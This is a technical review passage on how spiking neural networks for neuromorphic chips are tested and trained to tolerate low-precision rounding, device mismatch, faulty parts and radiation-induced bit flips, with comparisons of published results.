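The size of a rounding error is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a network loses. Sun and colleagues added errors of equal mean squared size to an 18-layer network for CIFAR-100. Errors in the input current that had the same sign at every time step reduced accuracy far more than errors that alternated in sign. They also reversed the sign of any error in the membrane potential that would have pushed it across the threshold, which removed almost all of the accuracy loss without changing the size of the errors. In both experiments, accuracy fell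 as the share of flipped spikes rose, with a rank correlation of −0.99. When the input is steady, weight rounding causes the more harmful, same-sign kind of error, because the same synapses contribute the same error at every time step.

The accuracy measured in a low-precision test depends on when the tester rounds the membrane potential. A chip stores the potential at a fixed number of bits and compares the stored number with the threshold, so it rounds before the neuron fires. Most published methods round after the reset, so they compare the full-precision potential with the threshold. Sun and colleagues tested one of these methods, from *PTQ4SNN* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), on CIFAR-100. With 4-bit potentials, accuracy was 73.71% when rounding after the reset and 63.55% when rounding before firing, compared with 73.78% at full precision. With 2-bit potentials, the two figures were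 70.23% and 1.00%, the latter no better than random guessing.

Accuracy collapses because rounding can move a potential across the firing threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a 2-bit potential can be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A potential of 0.85 rounds up to 1, and the neuron fires when it shouldn't. Sun and colleagues move the levels so that the threshold lies halfway between two of them, for example 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Rounding to the nearest level then can't move a potential across the threshold, and accuracy with 2-bit potentials rises to 68.60%.

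Some error remains because the neuron keeps the rounded value for the next step. With these levels, an input of 0.15 at every step rounds to 0 each time and never adds up, while an unrounded neuron with a β of 0.9 would fire at step 11. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect in one ImageNet network when they chose separate levels for each channel (a group of neurons that share weights). Some channels in the first layer had no level between zero and the threshold, and lost 73% of their spikes.

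### Rounding after training and during training

The way to get a low-precision network that takes the least computation is to train it at full precision and round it afterwards. These methods use a small set of unlabelled examples to choose the levels to round to; Sun and colleagues use 1,024 images for the weights and 256 for the potentials. In quantisation-aware training, the network computes with rounded numbers while it learns. Rounding has no useful slope, so the training algorithm ignores it when calculating the weight updates and applies them to a full-precision copy of the weights. The network learns to work with the levels it will have, but the training has to be repeated for every number of bits.

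The table compares the two approaches on CIFAR-100, with accuracy in percent. Both studies used 18-layer networks that ran for four time steps and rounded the potential before firing. The range for potentials in the last column covers two choices of levels, from −1 to 1 and from 0 to 1.

| Rounded part | Bits | After training, nearest level | After training, *SpikeQ* | Quantisation-aware training (Smith and colleagues) |
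|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 73.78 | 73.78 | 75.2 |
| Weights | 4 | 70.97 | 73.27 | 73.9 |
| Weights | 2 | 1.00 | 65.72 | 72.8 |
| Potentials | 4 | | 73.27 | 73.3 to 74.8 |
| Potentials | 2 | | 68.60 | 67.1 to 71.9 |
| Both | 4 | | 73.11 | |
| Both | 2 | | 57.49 | |

At 4 bits, a careful method that rounds after training loses less than a point, so there is little reason to retrain. At 2 bits, quantisation-aware training of the weights loses 2.4 points and *SpikeQ* loses 8.1, though the comparison is approximate because the networks and their training differ. Smith and colleagues lost only about one point at 2 bits when the network learned its weight levels instead of using evenly spaced ones. The network failed to train when they applied the same technique to the potentials. Differences of half a point mean little in these results, since the learned 4-bit weights scored slightly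 higher than the learned 8-bit ones.

Harder tasks need more bits. In *SpikeQ*, reducing both weights and potentials to 2 bits lowered accuracy from 92.60% to 88.50% on CIFAR-10 and, for a spiking transformer, from 72.04% to 36.83% on ImageNet. The same transformer still reached 70.49% at 4 bits. Results on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes of small photographs, are therefore a poor guide to how many bits a larger task needs.

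Fewer results cover event-camera data. Xie and colleagues rounded a spiking transformer after training and tested it over ten time steps on CIFAR10-DVS, a set of event-camera recordings of CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell from 71.80% at full precision to 70.80% with 4-bit weights and potentials that averaged about 4 bits. Three other methods scored between 61.20% and 67.30%. Biswas, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training*, trained 4-bit spiking networks on the same recordings and on N-Caltech101, another event-camera set. They kept the weights at full precision during training and penalised the squared distance between each weight and its nearest 4-bit level, so that the weights moved towards these levels before the final rounding.

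### Two early studies

Before these methods were developed, Pfeil, Potjans and colleagues asked in *Is a 4-bit synaptic weight resolution enough?* (2012) how few bits would suffice for the FACETS wafer-scale system, a forerunner of BrainScaleS. They calculated that the area for storing a weight doubles with each additional bit. At 4 bits, the storage took up as much of a synapse as its analog circuits, so a fifth bit would have made each synapse about one and a half times as large.

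Pfeil and colleagues focused on learning on the chip through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that strengthens a synapse when its input spike comes shortly before the neuron's output spike and weakens it when the order is reversed. With their settings, one pair of spikes 10 milliseconds apart changes a weight by at most about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adjacent 4-bit levels are 0.067 apart. The hardware therefore has to accumulate the effect of many spike pairs before it can move a weight by one level. In simulations of a network with such synapses, 4 bits were enough. They added that finer weights might not help, given the other limits of the synapse circuits.

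Stromatias, Neil and colleagues (2015) studied robustness in classification in *Robustness of spiking Deep Belief Networks*. A deep belief network is a stack of layers that learn one at a time to model their input. The researchers converted deep belief networks trained on handwritten digits into spiking networks and tested them with low-precision weights and noisy input spikes, with the digital SpiNNaker system in mind. The networks tolerated precision down to almost two bits, and training that took the target precision into account improved their performance by at least 30%.

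Most networks are now trained in software with gradients before they are loaded onto a chip, so the fine weight changes that worried Pfeil and colleagues happen at full precision. The tasks have grown from digit recognition to ImageNet, where two bits are clearly too few for *SpikeQ*. Both early studies concentrated on the weights, whereas current ones also round the membrane potentials. The 2015 finding that training for the target precision helps at very few bits has held up well.

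### Low precision and tolerance of other noise

High accuracy at 4 bits shows that a network tolerates rounding, but not how rounding affects its robustness to noisy input. Measuring that effect requires testing both the full-precision and the low-precision network, each with and without noise. If rounding lowers accuracy by one percentage point on clean inputs and five on noisy ones, the rounded network is less robust to noise, even if its clean accuracy is high.

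Results from non-spiking networks are mixed. In the earlier noise tests by Zhang and colleagues, rounding the internal signals of ResNet-18 reduced accuracy more on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, coarse rounding made VGG-11 more tolerant of noise but lowered its peak accuracy.

Rounding a spiking neuron's potential could also either remove noise or amplify it. If the rounding levels are 0.4 and 0.8, noise that moves a potential from 0.75 to 0.85 disappears because both values round to 0.8. Noise that moves it from 0.55 to 0.65 grows fourfold, from 0.1 to 0.4, because these values round to 0.4 and 0.8. Which case is more common depends on where the potentials lie.

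*Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian* (Zheng, Liu and Yang, 2026) reports high accuracy with 8-bit weights, and much better tolerance of weight noise and input noise than standard spiking networks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of precision, because the neurons also have random thresholds, which are a more likely cause of the improved tolerance. The section on training covers whether quantisation-aware training protects a network against analog noise.

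Rounding can also change a network's behaviour without changing its accuracy much. In the 18-layer CIFAR-100 network of Smith and colleagues, 6-bit weights gave 74.9% accuracy with the narrow range of levels and 73.7% with the wide one, but the wide-range network fired almost 30% more spikes. The extra spikes use energy and make lost and late spikes more likely. Smith and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between the network's distribution of firing rates and that of the full-precision network. This measure needs care, because in their own table the distance for potentials with levels from −1 to 1 grew from 0.0075 at 4 bits to 0.0221 at 8 bits, although more bits should bring the network closer to the original. They trained every network from scratch, so part of the distance probably comes from ordinary differences between training runs. A tester should also measure the distance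 between two full-precision networks that differ only in their random starting point.

### How the test goes wrong

The most common shortcut is to round only the weights. Biswas and colleagues justify this by noting that spikes are already quantised, but the membrane potentials that produce the spikes are not. When Xie and colleagues rounded the weights of a large spiking transformer to 4 bits with an existing method, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.90% to 74.12%. When they also rounded the potentials to 4 bits, on the same scale as the weights, it fell to 4.84%. Much of that drop came from the scale. In a smaller network, the same choice pushed 56.5% of the potentials to the end of their range, and Xie and colleagues' own method, which fits the scale to the potentials, scored 75.16% on the transformer. A test of the weights alone would have missed this loss, and would also have overstated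 the memory saved, because the potentials take up memory too. In the smaller transformer that Sun and colleagues tested, 4-bit weights reduced the memory for one image from 101 to 45.4 megabytes, and 4-bit potentials reduced it further to 13.0.

Researchers also often keep the first and last layers at higher precision, because errors there do the most damage. Biswas and colleagues do this, as do Xie and colleagues in their transformer experiments on images. This is reasonable on a processor that supports several precisions, but a chip with only 8-bit weights cannot store a full-precision layer. The stated number of bits can also be an average. Xie and colleagues give each channel 2, 4 or 8 bits. In their hardware estimate, they also keep the first layer's potentials at 16 bits, and they calculate a true average of 5.28 bits for a network labelled 4-bit. The "8-bit" result of Zheng and colleagues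 on CIFAR-10, 94.84%, comes from a network whose basic blocks use full-precision weights and signals. Readers therefore need to know the number of bits in every layer, for weights and potentials separately.

A subtle mistake is to round differently from the chip. The tester has to know at what point the chip rounds the potential, what rule it uses for the leak, and what it does when a number grows too large. Xylo holds such a number at the largest 16-bit value, whereas Nengo's code for Loihi models an overflow, in which a large positive number can turn into a large negative one. Such details are one reason a network can behave differently on two types of digital chip, which a later section covers. Zhang simulated small networks of integer neurons without a reset and found that their activity patterns depended strongly on the number of bits and on the scaling. The networks performed no task,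 so the simulations do not show how this affects accuracy.

A digital chip's arithmetic can be checked exactly. *HyVox* recorded the synaptic current, membrane potential and spike count of all 832 hidden neurons at every time step in Xylo's simulator, and worked out the integer update that reproduces them. Training used this update but left out three properties of the chip: delays between groups of neurons, the 16-bit limit on currents and potentials, and the cap of 31 spikes per hidden neuron and 15 per input channel at each time step. A network that stays well below these limits on the test set may still reach them when its input is louder or busier than any of the recordings.

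## Testing against device variation and faulty parts

Each copy of an analog chip has different errors, so the exact check used for digital chips doesn't work. Instead, the tester simulates many chips and measures how accuracy varies among them. Parts of either kind of chip can also fail outright, as when a memory cell is stuck at one value, and these failures need a separate test.

### Simulating a batch of chips

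The tester starts by listing the parameters that vary on the target hardware, usually weights, thresholds and time constants. Many tests vary only the weights, as Büchel and colleagues did for the heartbeat network. Such a test would miss, for example, two kinds of error in the two-synapse neuron from the first section. A time constant 13% too short, roughly one standard deviation on DYNAP-SE, lowers the neuron's β from 0.9 to 0.886. The potential at step 6 then reaches only 0.994, and the second spike disappears. If the threshold is 10% too high instead, the neuron fires at step 4 rather than step 3 and does not fire again.

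Each parameter then needs a realistic mismatch level ζ, preferably measured on the target hardware. Olin-Ammentorp and colleagues, for example, compared the weight errors their randomly firing networks could tolerate with those expected of hafnium-oxide memristors, and concluded that such a network could tolerate the memristors' errors.

The random draws follow the mismatch formula from the first section, with some corrections. In *Hardware Implementation of Spiking Neural Networks Using Time-To-First-Spike Encoding*, Oh, Kwon and colleagues (2020) multiply each weight by a random factor with a mean of 1. They also replace zero weights, which the basic formula would leave unchanged, with small random values that have the same standard deviation as the factor. If the largest weight is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, a zero weight is typically off by 0.1, but a weight of 0.1 is off by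 only 0.01. Giving every weight a small random error of the same typical size, in addition to the proportional one, would avoid this jump.

Oh and colleagues also vary the thresholds and set any negative value to zero. At a ζ of 0.5, this affects 2% of neurons, which then fire at the first positive input. These neurons are effectively broken, so low accuracy at that level reflects both mismatch and outright failure unless the lower limit on thresholds is well above zero.

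To include errors that a whole chip shares, the tester can give each simulated chip a common error as well:

θ_chip,i = θ_i · (1 + ζ_shared · g + ζ_local · ε_i)

Here g is a single standard normal draw for the whole chip, and ε_i is a separate standard normal draw for each circuit. If ζ_local is 0.1 and ζ_shared is 0.05, the local errors in a sum over 100 equal weights shrink to 1%, but the shared error stays at 5%.

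The tester then measures accuracy on a few hundred such chips. It helps to vary each parameter alone first, to find where the loss comes from, and then all of them together, to measure what a user would experience. When comparing two networks of the same design, the tester should use the same random draws for both, so that chance differences between chips don't favor either one. The report should give ζ for every parameter, along with the mean accuracy, the accuracy of the worst chip and the yield.

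Oh and colleagues checked their simplified simulation against a detailed circuit simulation of a network with 128 hidden neurons. On 1,000 handwritten digits, the circuit simulation classified 94.9% correctly and the simplified one 95.0%. Both used ideal devices, so the comparison does not test whether the simplified simulation models device variation accurately.

### From one simulated neuron to a whole system

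Designers need to know how much a chip's devices will vary before the chip is made, so they estimate this with circuit simulators, which can shift each transistor's properties at random using statistics from the factory that will make the chip. Simulating a complete network this way would take far too long. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the job into two stages.

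Qu and colleagues' accelerator steers a simulated predator towards a moving prey. Four input neurons encode two distances and two angles, 30 hidden neurons process them, and the spike count of a single output neuron sets the next turn. Memristors store the weights. In the first stage of testing, Qu and colleagues simulated a single neuron circuit many times, each time with different random transistor errors, and recorded its membrane voltage and output spike. In the second stage, they simulated the whole system in a simpler form for 200 chips, assigning each neuron in each chip one of the recorded samples at random.

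The errors caused a moderate spread in the membrane voltages and small shifts in spike timing. In the two example pursuits that Qu and colleagues plot, the predator's paths on different simulated chips stay close together, but they give no capture rate for the 200 chips. Their headline figure of 96%, or 480 captures in 500 pursuits, comes from a separate test without the random neuron errors, so it can't be used to estimate yield. The task also tolerates errors better than classification does, because the predator measures its position again after every move and can correct an earlier mistake.

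The method's first stage includes both mismatch between neighbouring transistors and variation in the manufacturing process, which tends to shift all the circuits on a chip the same way. But each neuron draws its own sample, so the method treats these shared shifts as independent, and they partly cancel across the 30 hidden neurons. Simulating the neuron once for each of several process conditions, and having all neurons on a simulated chip draw from the same condition, would fix this flaw with little extra work.

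The samples cover only the neuron circuits. Qu and colleagues model the memristors separately, with read noise that depends on the device's resistance. By their formula, the current fluctuates by about 0.8% in a 29-kilohm device and about 19% in a 2-megohm device. Since high resistance represents a small weight, the relative error of small weights is about 25 times that of the largest, and a single ζ for all weights would model this memory poorly. The simulation redraws the noise every 10 nanoseconds, so it is trial noise, and a 60-nanosecond spike averages over six draws.

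### Which variations do the most damage

How disturbances rank depends on the strength of each one, and published tests rarely use comparable strengths. Zheng and colleagues tested three kinds of noise on networks with 1,000 hidden neurons that classify handwritten digits. The table gives the accuracy in percent of an ordinary spiking network and of their own, which is designed to have neurons with random thresholds.

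| Noise at test time | Strength (standard deviation) | Ordinary | Random thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.05 of the largest weight | 96.0 | 98.6 |
| Weights | 0.20 of the largest weight | 29.9 | 96.5 |
| Input pixels | 0.25 | 69.5 | 81.9 |
| Thresholds, with limited input | 0.47 | 95.3 | 98.4 to 98.7 |
| Thresholds, with limited input | 0.97 | 82.4 | 98.4 to 98.6 |

Weight noise looks by far the worst for the ordinary network, but Zheng and colleagues scale it to the largest weight, and most trained weights are much smaller. For a weight one tenth the size of the largest, noise of 0.20 is equivalent to a ζ of 2, far beyond the spread of any usable chip. The threshold rows combine threshold noise with a second disturbance, because the researchers also capped each neuron's input at the average threshold to imitate a limited voltage range. Their own network is almost unaffected by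 threshold noise, as expected, since it trained with random thresholds.

Low precision did much less harm than any of these. With 8-bit weights and a single hidden layer of 10 to 100 neurons, the random-threshold network scored from 0.4 points below to 1.8 points above an ordinary spiking network with 32-bit weights.

*Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that noise in the membrane potential is more destructive than noise in the synapses. The paper compares several training methods based on the information bottleneck, which discourages a network from retaining input details it does not need for the answer. When the standard deviation of the membrane noise rose from 1 to 5, the accuracy of the paper's own method on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.18% to 64.45%. Under synaptic noise of strength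 5, the same method scored 62.98% on CIFAR-100, less than two points below its best accuracy without noise.

Zha and colleagues' comparison of synaptic and membrane noise is useless for judging mismatch, because they added the synaptic noise to the weight updates during training. A training algorithm can correct the error from a slightly wrong update in the next one, but a manufacturing error in a finished chip stays uncorrected. The membrane noise disturbs the neurons directly at every time step, so the study compares noise in learning with noise in the running network.

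Kolesnikov and colleagues tested only noise that was redrawn at every step in the hidden neurons of a running network. Multiplicative noise in the membrane potential did the most damage. A neuron that receives mostly negative input can drift to a very low potential, where noise proportional to the potential becomes very large and the neuron stops firing. When the researchers passed the input through a function that kept it positive, this noise lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Additive noise in the input current then did the most damage, lowering accuracy by about five points at the highest strength. On a chip, the supply voltage limits how far a potential can fall, so a simulation without a lower limit probably exaggerates the danger of multiplicative noise.

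None of these three studies ranks the parameters under mismatch. Oh and colleagues come closer to mismatch conditions, because they transfer each weight to its device once and keep the resulting error. They simulated variation in weights and thresholds, as well as dead synapses and dead neurons, in networks with one hidden layer that classify handwritten digits. A first-spike network was more fragile than a rate-coded network of the same size, and the loss of accuracy was especially severe with few hidden neurons.

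They blame the code's reliance on single spikes. This explains the effect of lost spikes better than the effects of mismatch or dead neurons. A rate code's many spikes do not average out mismatch, and a dead neuron is silent under either code. Another likely reason is that a first-spike neuron fires as soon as it reaches its threshold, when only the earliest inputs have arrived. Its firing time therefore depends on fewer synapses, so their errors cancel less.

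Oh and colleagues recommend programming the weights more precisely by reading each device after writing it and correcting it if necessary. Qu and colleagues program their memristors this way. This method reduces errors in the weights but does not change the thresholds or time constants.

### Noise as large as the largest weight

*Robustness to Noisy Synaptic Weights in Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020), summarised on the project page *Noise Robustness in SNNs*, suggests that weight noise may do little harm to spiking networks. With noise at 100% of the largest weight, a spiking network that classifies handwritten digits lost less than 0.2% of accuracy, while a non-spiking network lost 75%. In the work of Zheng and colleagues, one-fifth as much noise reduced an ordinary network to 29.9% accuracy.

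On the project page, Li and colleagues attribute the robustness to the accumulation of spikes over time, with a signal-to-noise ratio that rises with the number of spikes per synapse. Fixed errors do not average out over time, so the noise must have changed from spike to spike. With noise as large as the largest weight, 100 spikes through a synapse of half that weight give a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 if the noise is redrawn for each spike, but only 0.5 if it is fixed.

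The result of Li and colleagues is therefore evidence about trial noise, such as memristor read noise, and not about mismatch. Fixed errors of that size would break almost any network, because a weight one tenth the size of the largest would have the wrong sign on 46% of chips.

In the comparison with the non-spiking network, a large part of the gap between 0.2% and 75% comes from the number of noise samples and not from the spikes. A non-spiking network normally processes each image once, so each weight gets a single random error, whereas the spiking network averages over many. Running the non-spiking network many times with fresh noise and averaging its sums would give it much of the same protection, but would take more computation.

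Drawing the errors before the loop over time steps simulates mismatch, while drawing them inside the loop simulates trial noise. To judge a claim about weight noise, a reader needs to know which method was used and whether the noise scales with each weight or with the largest one. The two versions differ only in the position of one line of code, so a tester can easily run both.

### Parts that fail outright

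Mismatch makes a part slightly wrong, whereas a fault stops it from working as designed. Faults come from manufacturing defects, from wear, and from particles that strike the chip. To simulate one, the tester replaces the output or the stored value of a single neuron or synapse. Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *SpikeFI*, published an open-source tool with a library of such faults, including these:

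| Fault | How the simulation represents it |
|---|---|
| Dead neuron | Never spikes |
| Saturated neuron | Spikes at every time step, even without input |
| Dead synapse | Weight of 0 |
| Saturated synapse | Extreme positive or negative weight |
| Flipped bit | One bit of the stored weight reversed |
| Shifted parameter | Threshold, time constant or weight multiplied by a chosen factor |

The tool first runs the healthy network and stores the spikes of every layer. It then injects a fault, restarts the calculation at the faulty layer, and stops early if that layer's output has not changed. These shortcuts, together with processing many inputs at once, cut the running time by about 85%, and nearly 190,000 injections took about three and a half days. The researchers could therefore simulate death and saturation in every neuron in the network, whereas the SpikingJET study relied on a random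 sample of faults.

The tests used two rate-coded networks. One classifies N-MNIST, a set of event-camera recordings of handwritten digits, with 97.8% accuracy, and the other classifies DVS-Gesture with 86.4% accuracy. A dead output neuron in the digit network lowered accuracy by about 10 points, because the network could no longer recognise one of the ten digits. A saturated output neuron reduced accuracy to about 10%, because it always had the most spikes and the network therefore chose its class for every input. Faults in the hidden layers mostly had little effect. In the digit network, single faults in the first two layers did not change accuracy, and only 2% of the neurons in the third layer affected it when faulty.

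Synapse faults showed the same asymmetry. Few of the dead or strongly negative synapses between the last two layers affected accuracy, and the losses were mostly small. Strongly positive synapses reduced accuracy more because they can make the receiving neuron fire almost constantly.

Random sampling can easily miss dangerous faults because a fault's effect depends heavily on its location. The published number of injections implies about 6,500 neurons in the digit network. If one neuron in 10,000 is faulty, nearly half of all chips have at least one faulty neuron, but only one chip in a thousand has a fault among its ten output neurons. A tester who simulates 200 chips would therefore probably never see a faulty output neuron, which is the worst case. Testing every output neuron takes less work because there are so few.

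The tool also shifted thresholds and time constants in one neuron at a time. Only shifts in the output layer had a noticeable effect. The digit network kept its accuracy until an output neuron's threshold or time constant fell to about 40% of its intended value, while the gesture network lost accuracy with even small shifts. This test cannot replace simulating mismatch, because a network that tolerates any single shift may still fail when all of its thresholds are slightly wrong at once.

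### Stuck memory cells

Putra, Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *RescueSNN*, studied permanent faults in a digital accelerator with 8-bit weights. Memory cells stuck at 1, which can only raise a weight, did more harm than cells stuck at 0, which can only lower it, because raised weights make neurons fire for inputs they should ignore. They also disabled each of a neuron's four operations separately. The loss of accuracy was tolerable when neurons could not add input, leak or send spikes. Accuracy fell sharply when neurons could not reset, because they fired continuously after reaching the threshold.

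In Putra and colleagues' network, several neurons recognise each class, so the others can still do so if one dies. The digit network in the *SpikeFI* tests, like a typical classifier, has only one output neuron per class, so the finding that dead neurons are tolerable does not apply to its last layer. Putra and colleagues' warning about neurons that never stop firing does apply there, and the *SpikeFI* results support it.

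Putra and colleagues then worked around the faults without retraining. If the factory test identifies the faulty cells, the chip can rotate the bits of a weight so that the least important bit occupies the bad cell. For example, a weight of 100 is 01100100 in binary, and a top bit stuck at 1 turns it into 228. After rotation, the stuck cell holds the lowest bit and the weight becomes 101. The method also avoids using neurons with a broken reset. It raised accuracy on handwritten digits by up to 80% compared with the same faulty chip without the method, but needed about 36% more chip area. The largest gains came at extreme fault rates, up to half of all possible fault locations, and a factory would normally discard such chips.

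Analog memories have a different problem, because a weight is often the difference between the conductances of two devices. Oh and colleagues store a positive weight in one device and keep its partner at the minimum conductance. For example, if conductances range from 0.02 to 1, a weight of 0.40 is stored as 0.42 − 0.02. They simulate dead devices, which conduct nothing, but memristors can also stick at a high conductance.

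| Fault | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| Partner device dead | 0.42 |
| Main device dead | −0.02 |
| Main device stuck at maximum | 0.98 |
| Partner device stuck at maximum | −0.58 |

A dead device causes an error no larger than the weight itself, but a device stuck at its maximum conductance can reverse the weight's sign and cause a large error even where the weight was small. Testing with dead devices alone is therefore too mild for an array in which devices also stick at high conductance. Fahimi and colleagues found stuck devices in their titanium-oxide array, so this is a practical concern.

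Resilience to hardware faults also depends on the training method. *Resilience and Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) compares two methods based on backpropagation, one that uses a fixed random network, and one that evolves networks. Networks produced by the four methods differed greatly in their resilience to simulated hardware failures. A fault test of one network is therefore weak evidence about the resilience of a differently trained network of similar size and accuracy.

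### Flipped bits and radiation

A particle from cosmic radiation can reverse a stored bit without damaging the cell. The effect depends on which bit it hits. Suppose an 8-bit signed weight has the value 64. Reversing its lowest bit gives 65, and reversing its highest gives −64. In the *SpikeFI* tests, reversing higher bits reduced accuracy more. In the digit network, reversing even the lowest bit affected accuracy for many synapses, which is surprising for a change of one level in 256. Perhaps a few digits lay so close to the decision boundary that almost any change caused the network to misclassify them.

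How long the error lasts depends on what the cell stores. A wrong membrane potential fades with the leak, so at a β of 0.9 only about 1% of the error remains after 44 steps, although the neuron may already have sent false spikes. A wrong weight stays until the chip reloads its weights. A tester should therefore simulate a flipped potential as a single event and a flipped weight as a fault that lasts for the rest of the run. Reloading the weights at regular intervals limits how long a flipped weight can do harm.

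Software can show which bit flips matter but not how often they happen, so engineers put a working chip in a particle beam and count the flips. Suppose a memory of 256 by 256 weights with 8 bits each has 10 flips after a billion neutrons per square centimetre. At sea level, roughly 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour, so one such chip would have a flipped weight bit about every 880 years. A million chips would have about three flips a day in total. Satellites and aircraft are exposed to far more radiation, so the same chip needs much more careful testing for use there.

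A radiation beam also hits the circuits that route spikes and control the chip. *SpikeFI* injects faults only into neurons and synapses, so it cannot reproduce a control logic failure that makes the chip stop responding.

### When a pass on mismatch tells nothing about faults

A mismatch simulation multiplies every parameter by a random factor close to 1. A stuck memristor can turn a weight of 0.01 into 1. If the factor has a standard deviation (ζ) of 0.1, that change would take an error of 990 standard deviations, so no batch of simulated chips will contain such an error. A realistic spread of thresholds will not produce a neuron that fires constantly without input either.

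Passing this test gives some evidence that a network can tolerate dead synapses scattered through its hidden layers. For a neuron with 100 active synapses of equal weight, a ζ of 0.3 typically changes the sum by three weights, as much as losing three synapses. A network that keeps its accuracy on hundreds of chips with this much variation should therefore survive a few dead synapses per neuron. It may still fail completely if one output neuron saturates, because no other output neuron can average out the error.

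Estimating the yield of an analog chip requires testing for both device mismatch and faulty parts. If 98% of simulated chips reach the required accuracy under mismatch, and 1% of chips independently have a fault that ruins the answer, the yield is about 97%. A digital chip passes any mismatch test, but a single stuck bit in the reset of an output neuron can make it give the same answer to every input.

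## Training a network to tolerate disturbance

The tests described so far measure how well a finished network tolerates noise, rounding, mismatch and faults. Engineers can also introduce these disturbances during training, so that the network learns weights that still work when the hardware reproduces them slightly inaccurately. This often raises the test scores considerably but makes them harder to interpret, because the network was trained with the same disturbance that the test applies.

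### Adding noise to the weights

The simplest method is to disturb the weights during training, which Büchel, Faber and Muir trace to work by Murray and Edwards in 1994. For each batch of training examples, the program adds a random error to every weight, runs the network with these disturbed weights, and calculates how each weight should change. It applies the changes to the undisturbed weights and draws new errors for the next batch. Every batch therefore runs on a different simulated chip, and training favours weights that work on most of these chips.

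Changing the weights of the two-synapse neuron from the first section makes it more tolerant of variation. Its original weights are 0.7 and 0.5, and it should fire at steps 3 and 6. With a ζ of 0.1 in both weights, its output is wrong on about 40% of simulated chips, almost always because it fires once instead of twice. With weights of 0.6 and 0.75, it fires at the same steps without variation, and its output is wrong on only about 3% of chips with the same ζ. The potential reaches 1.24 and 1.33 when the neuron should fire, compared with 1.07 and 1.04 for the original weights, and stays below 0.72 at all other steps. The weights of a real network cannot be changed as freely, because they also have to give the right response to every other input.

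For small errors, the noise acts like a penalty on sensitivity. If o is one of the network's outputs, independent errors with a standard deviation of ζ|θ| give it a variance of about

ζ² · Σ θᵢ² (∂o/∂θᵢ)²

where ∂o/∂θᵢ is the change in the output per unit of change in weight i. Training can reduce this sum by spreading the computation over many weights, so that no single one matters much.

The training noise has to resemble the errors on the target hardware. The networks of Büchel, Faber and Muir learned larger weights when the errors had a fixed size, the loophole described earlier, but not when the errors were proportional to each weight. In some memory arrays, the error scales with the largest weight in a layer, so a single outlier makes all the other weights noisier. Clipping the weights reduces this error. If the largest weight is 10 and the error is 5% of it, every weight is off by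 about 0.5, but after clipping at 3 the error is 0.15. *Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons* (2025) limits weights to between −5 and 5 in the first two layers and between −3 and 3 in the last. It also penalises large weights, and attributes a reduction in the harm from conductance variations to this penalty.

Training noise can be based on device measurements instead of a generic normal distribution. *Otters++* (2026) describes a spiking transformer that uses a first-spike code and computes with optical devices. Training draws each device's response from a normal distribution around the measured average for that spike time and cuts off any value outside the measured range. The measurements cover variation from run to run, so this training prepares the network for that variation but not necessarily for fixed differences between devices.

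### Searching for the worst nearby weights

Random errors seldom combine in the most harmful way. The method of Büchel, Faber and Muir searches for harmful combinations, much as an adversarial attack searches for harmful changes to an input. For each batch of examples, it does the following:

1. It starts from a random point very close to the current weights.
2. It calculates, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would change the network's output more.
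3. It moves every weight in that direction by ζ|θ|/N, where N is the number of search steps.
4. It pulls back any weight that is now more than ζ|θ| from its original value, and returns to step 2 until it has taken N steps.

The result is a set of attacked weights, Θ*. The program then updates the original weights Θ to reduce the loss

L = L_task(Θ) + β · KL( f(Θ, X), f(Θ*, X) )

L_task is the ordinary training loss, and β sets the importance of robustness. f(Θ, X) is the network's output for the batch X, expressed as a probability for each class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the network gives two classes 90% and 10%, and the attacked weights give 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23. If the attacked weights give 88% and 12%, it is 0.002.

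The separate penalty solves a problem specific to attacks on weights. Training and the attack change the same weights, so if both used the task loss, each training update would tend to undo the attack and the network would learn nothing. The penalty also needs no labels, because it measures only whether the output changes.

The search multiplies training time by roughly the number of steps, but a single step still gives good results. For a larger non-spiking image classifier, the researchers used three steps and started from a network they had already trained in the ordinary way.

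They compared the search against weight noise (ζ = 0.3 during training) and dropout, which switched off each neuron with a probability of 0.3. The table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, of their two spiking networks, one that sorts heartbeats into four classes and one that sorts spoken commands into six.

| Training | Heartbeat, clean | ζ = 0.3 | ζ = 0.7 | Speech, clean | ζ = 0.3 | ζ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
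| Ordinary | 99.07 | 92.97 | 58.67 | 80.86 | 72.31 | 40.70 |
| Dropout | 98.10 | 94.85 | 74.24 | 79.02 | 77.18 | 55.96 |
| Weight noise | 99.25 | 98.59 | 80.00 | 81.33 | 78.05 | 49.19 |
| Worst-case search | 99.10 | 96.34 | 70.07 | 82.48 | 79.80 | 60.23 |
| Noise and search | 99.07 | 98.45 | 82.02 | 81.52 | 79.57 | 58.03 |

The "robust training" in the earlier heartbeat comparison combined weight noise and the search, but weight noise alone gives nearly all the benefit on that task. The search helps more on speech, where it beats weight noise by 1.8 points at ζ = 0.3 and by 11 points at ζ = 0.7. At ζ = 0.1, which is closer to real chips, the difference is only 0.9 points. Weight noise is therefore the better method to try first when computing time is limited. Neither method lowered clean accuracy, whereas dropout lowered it by one to two points.

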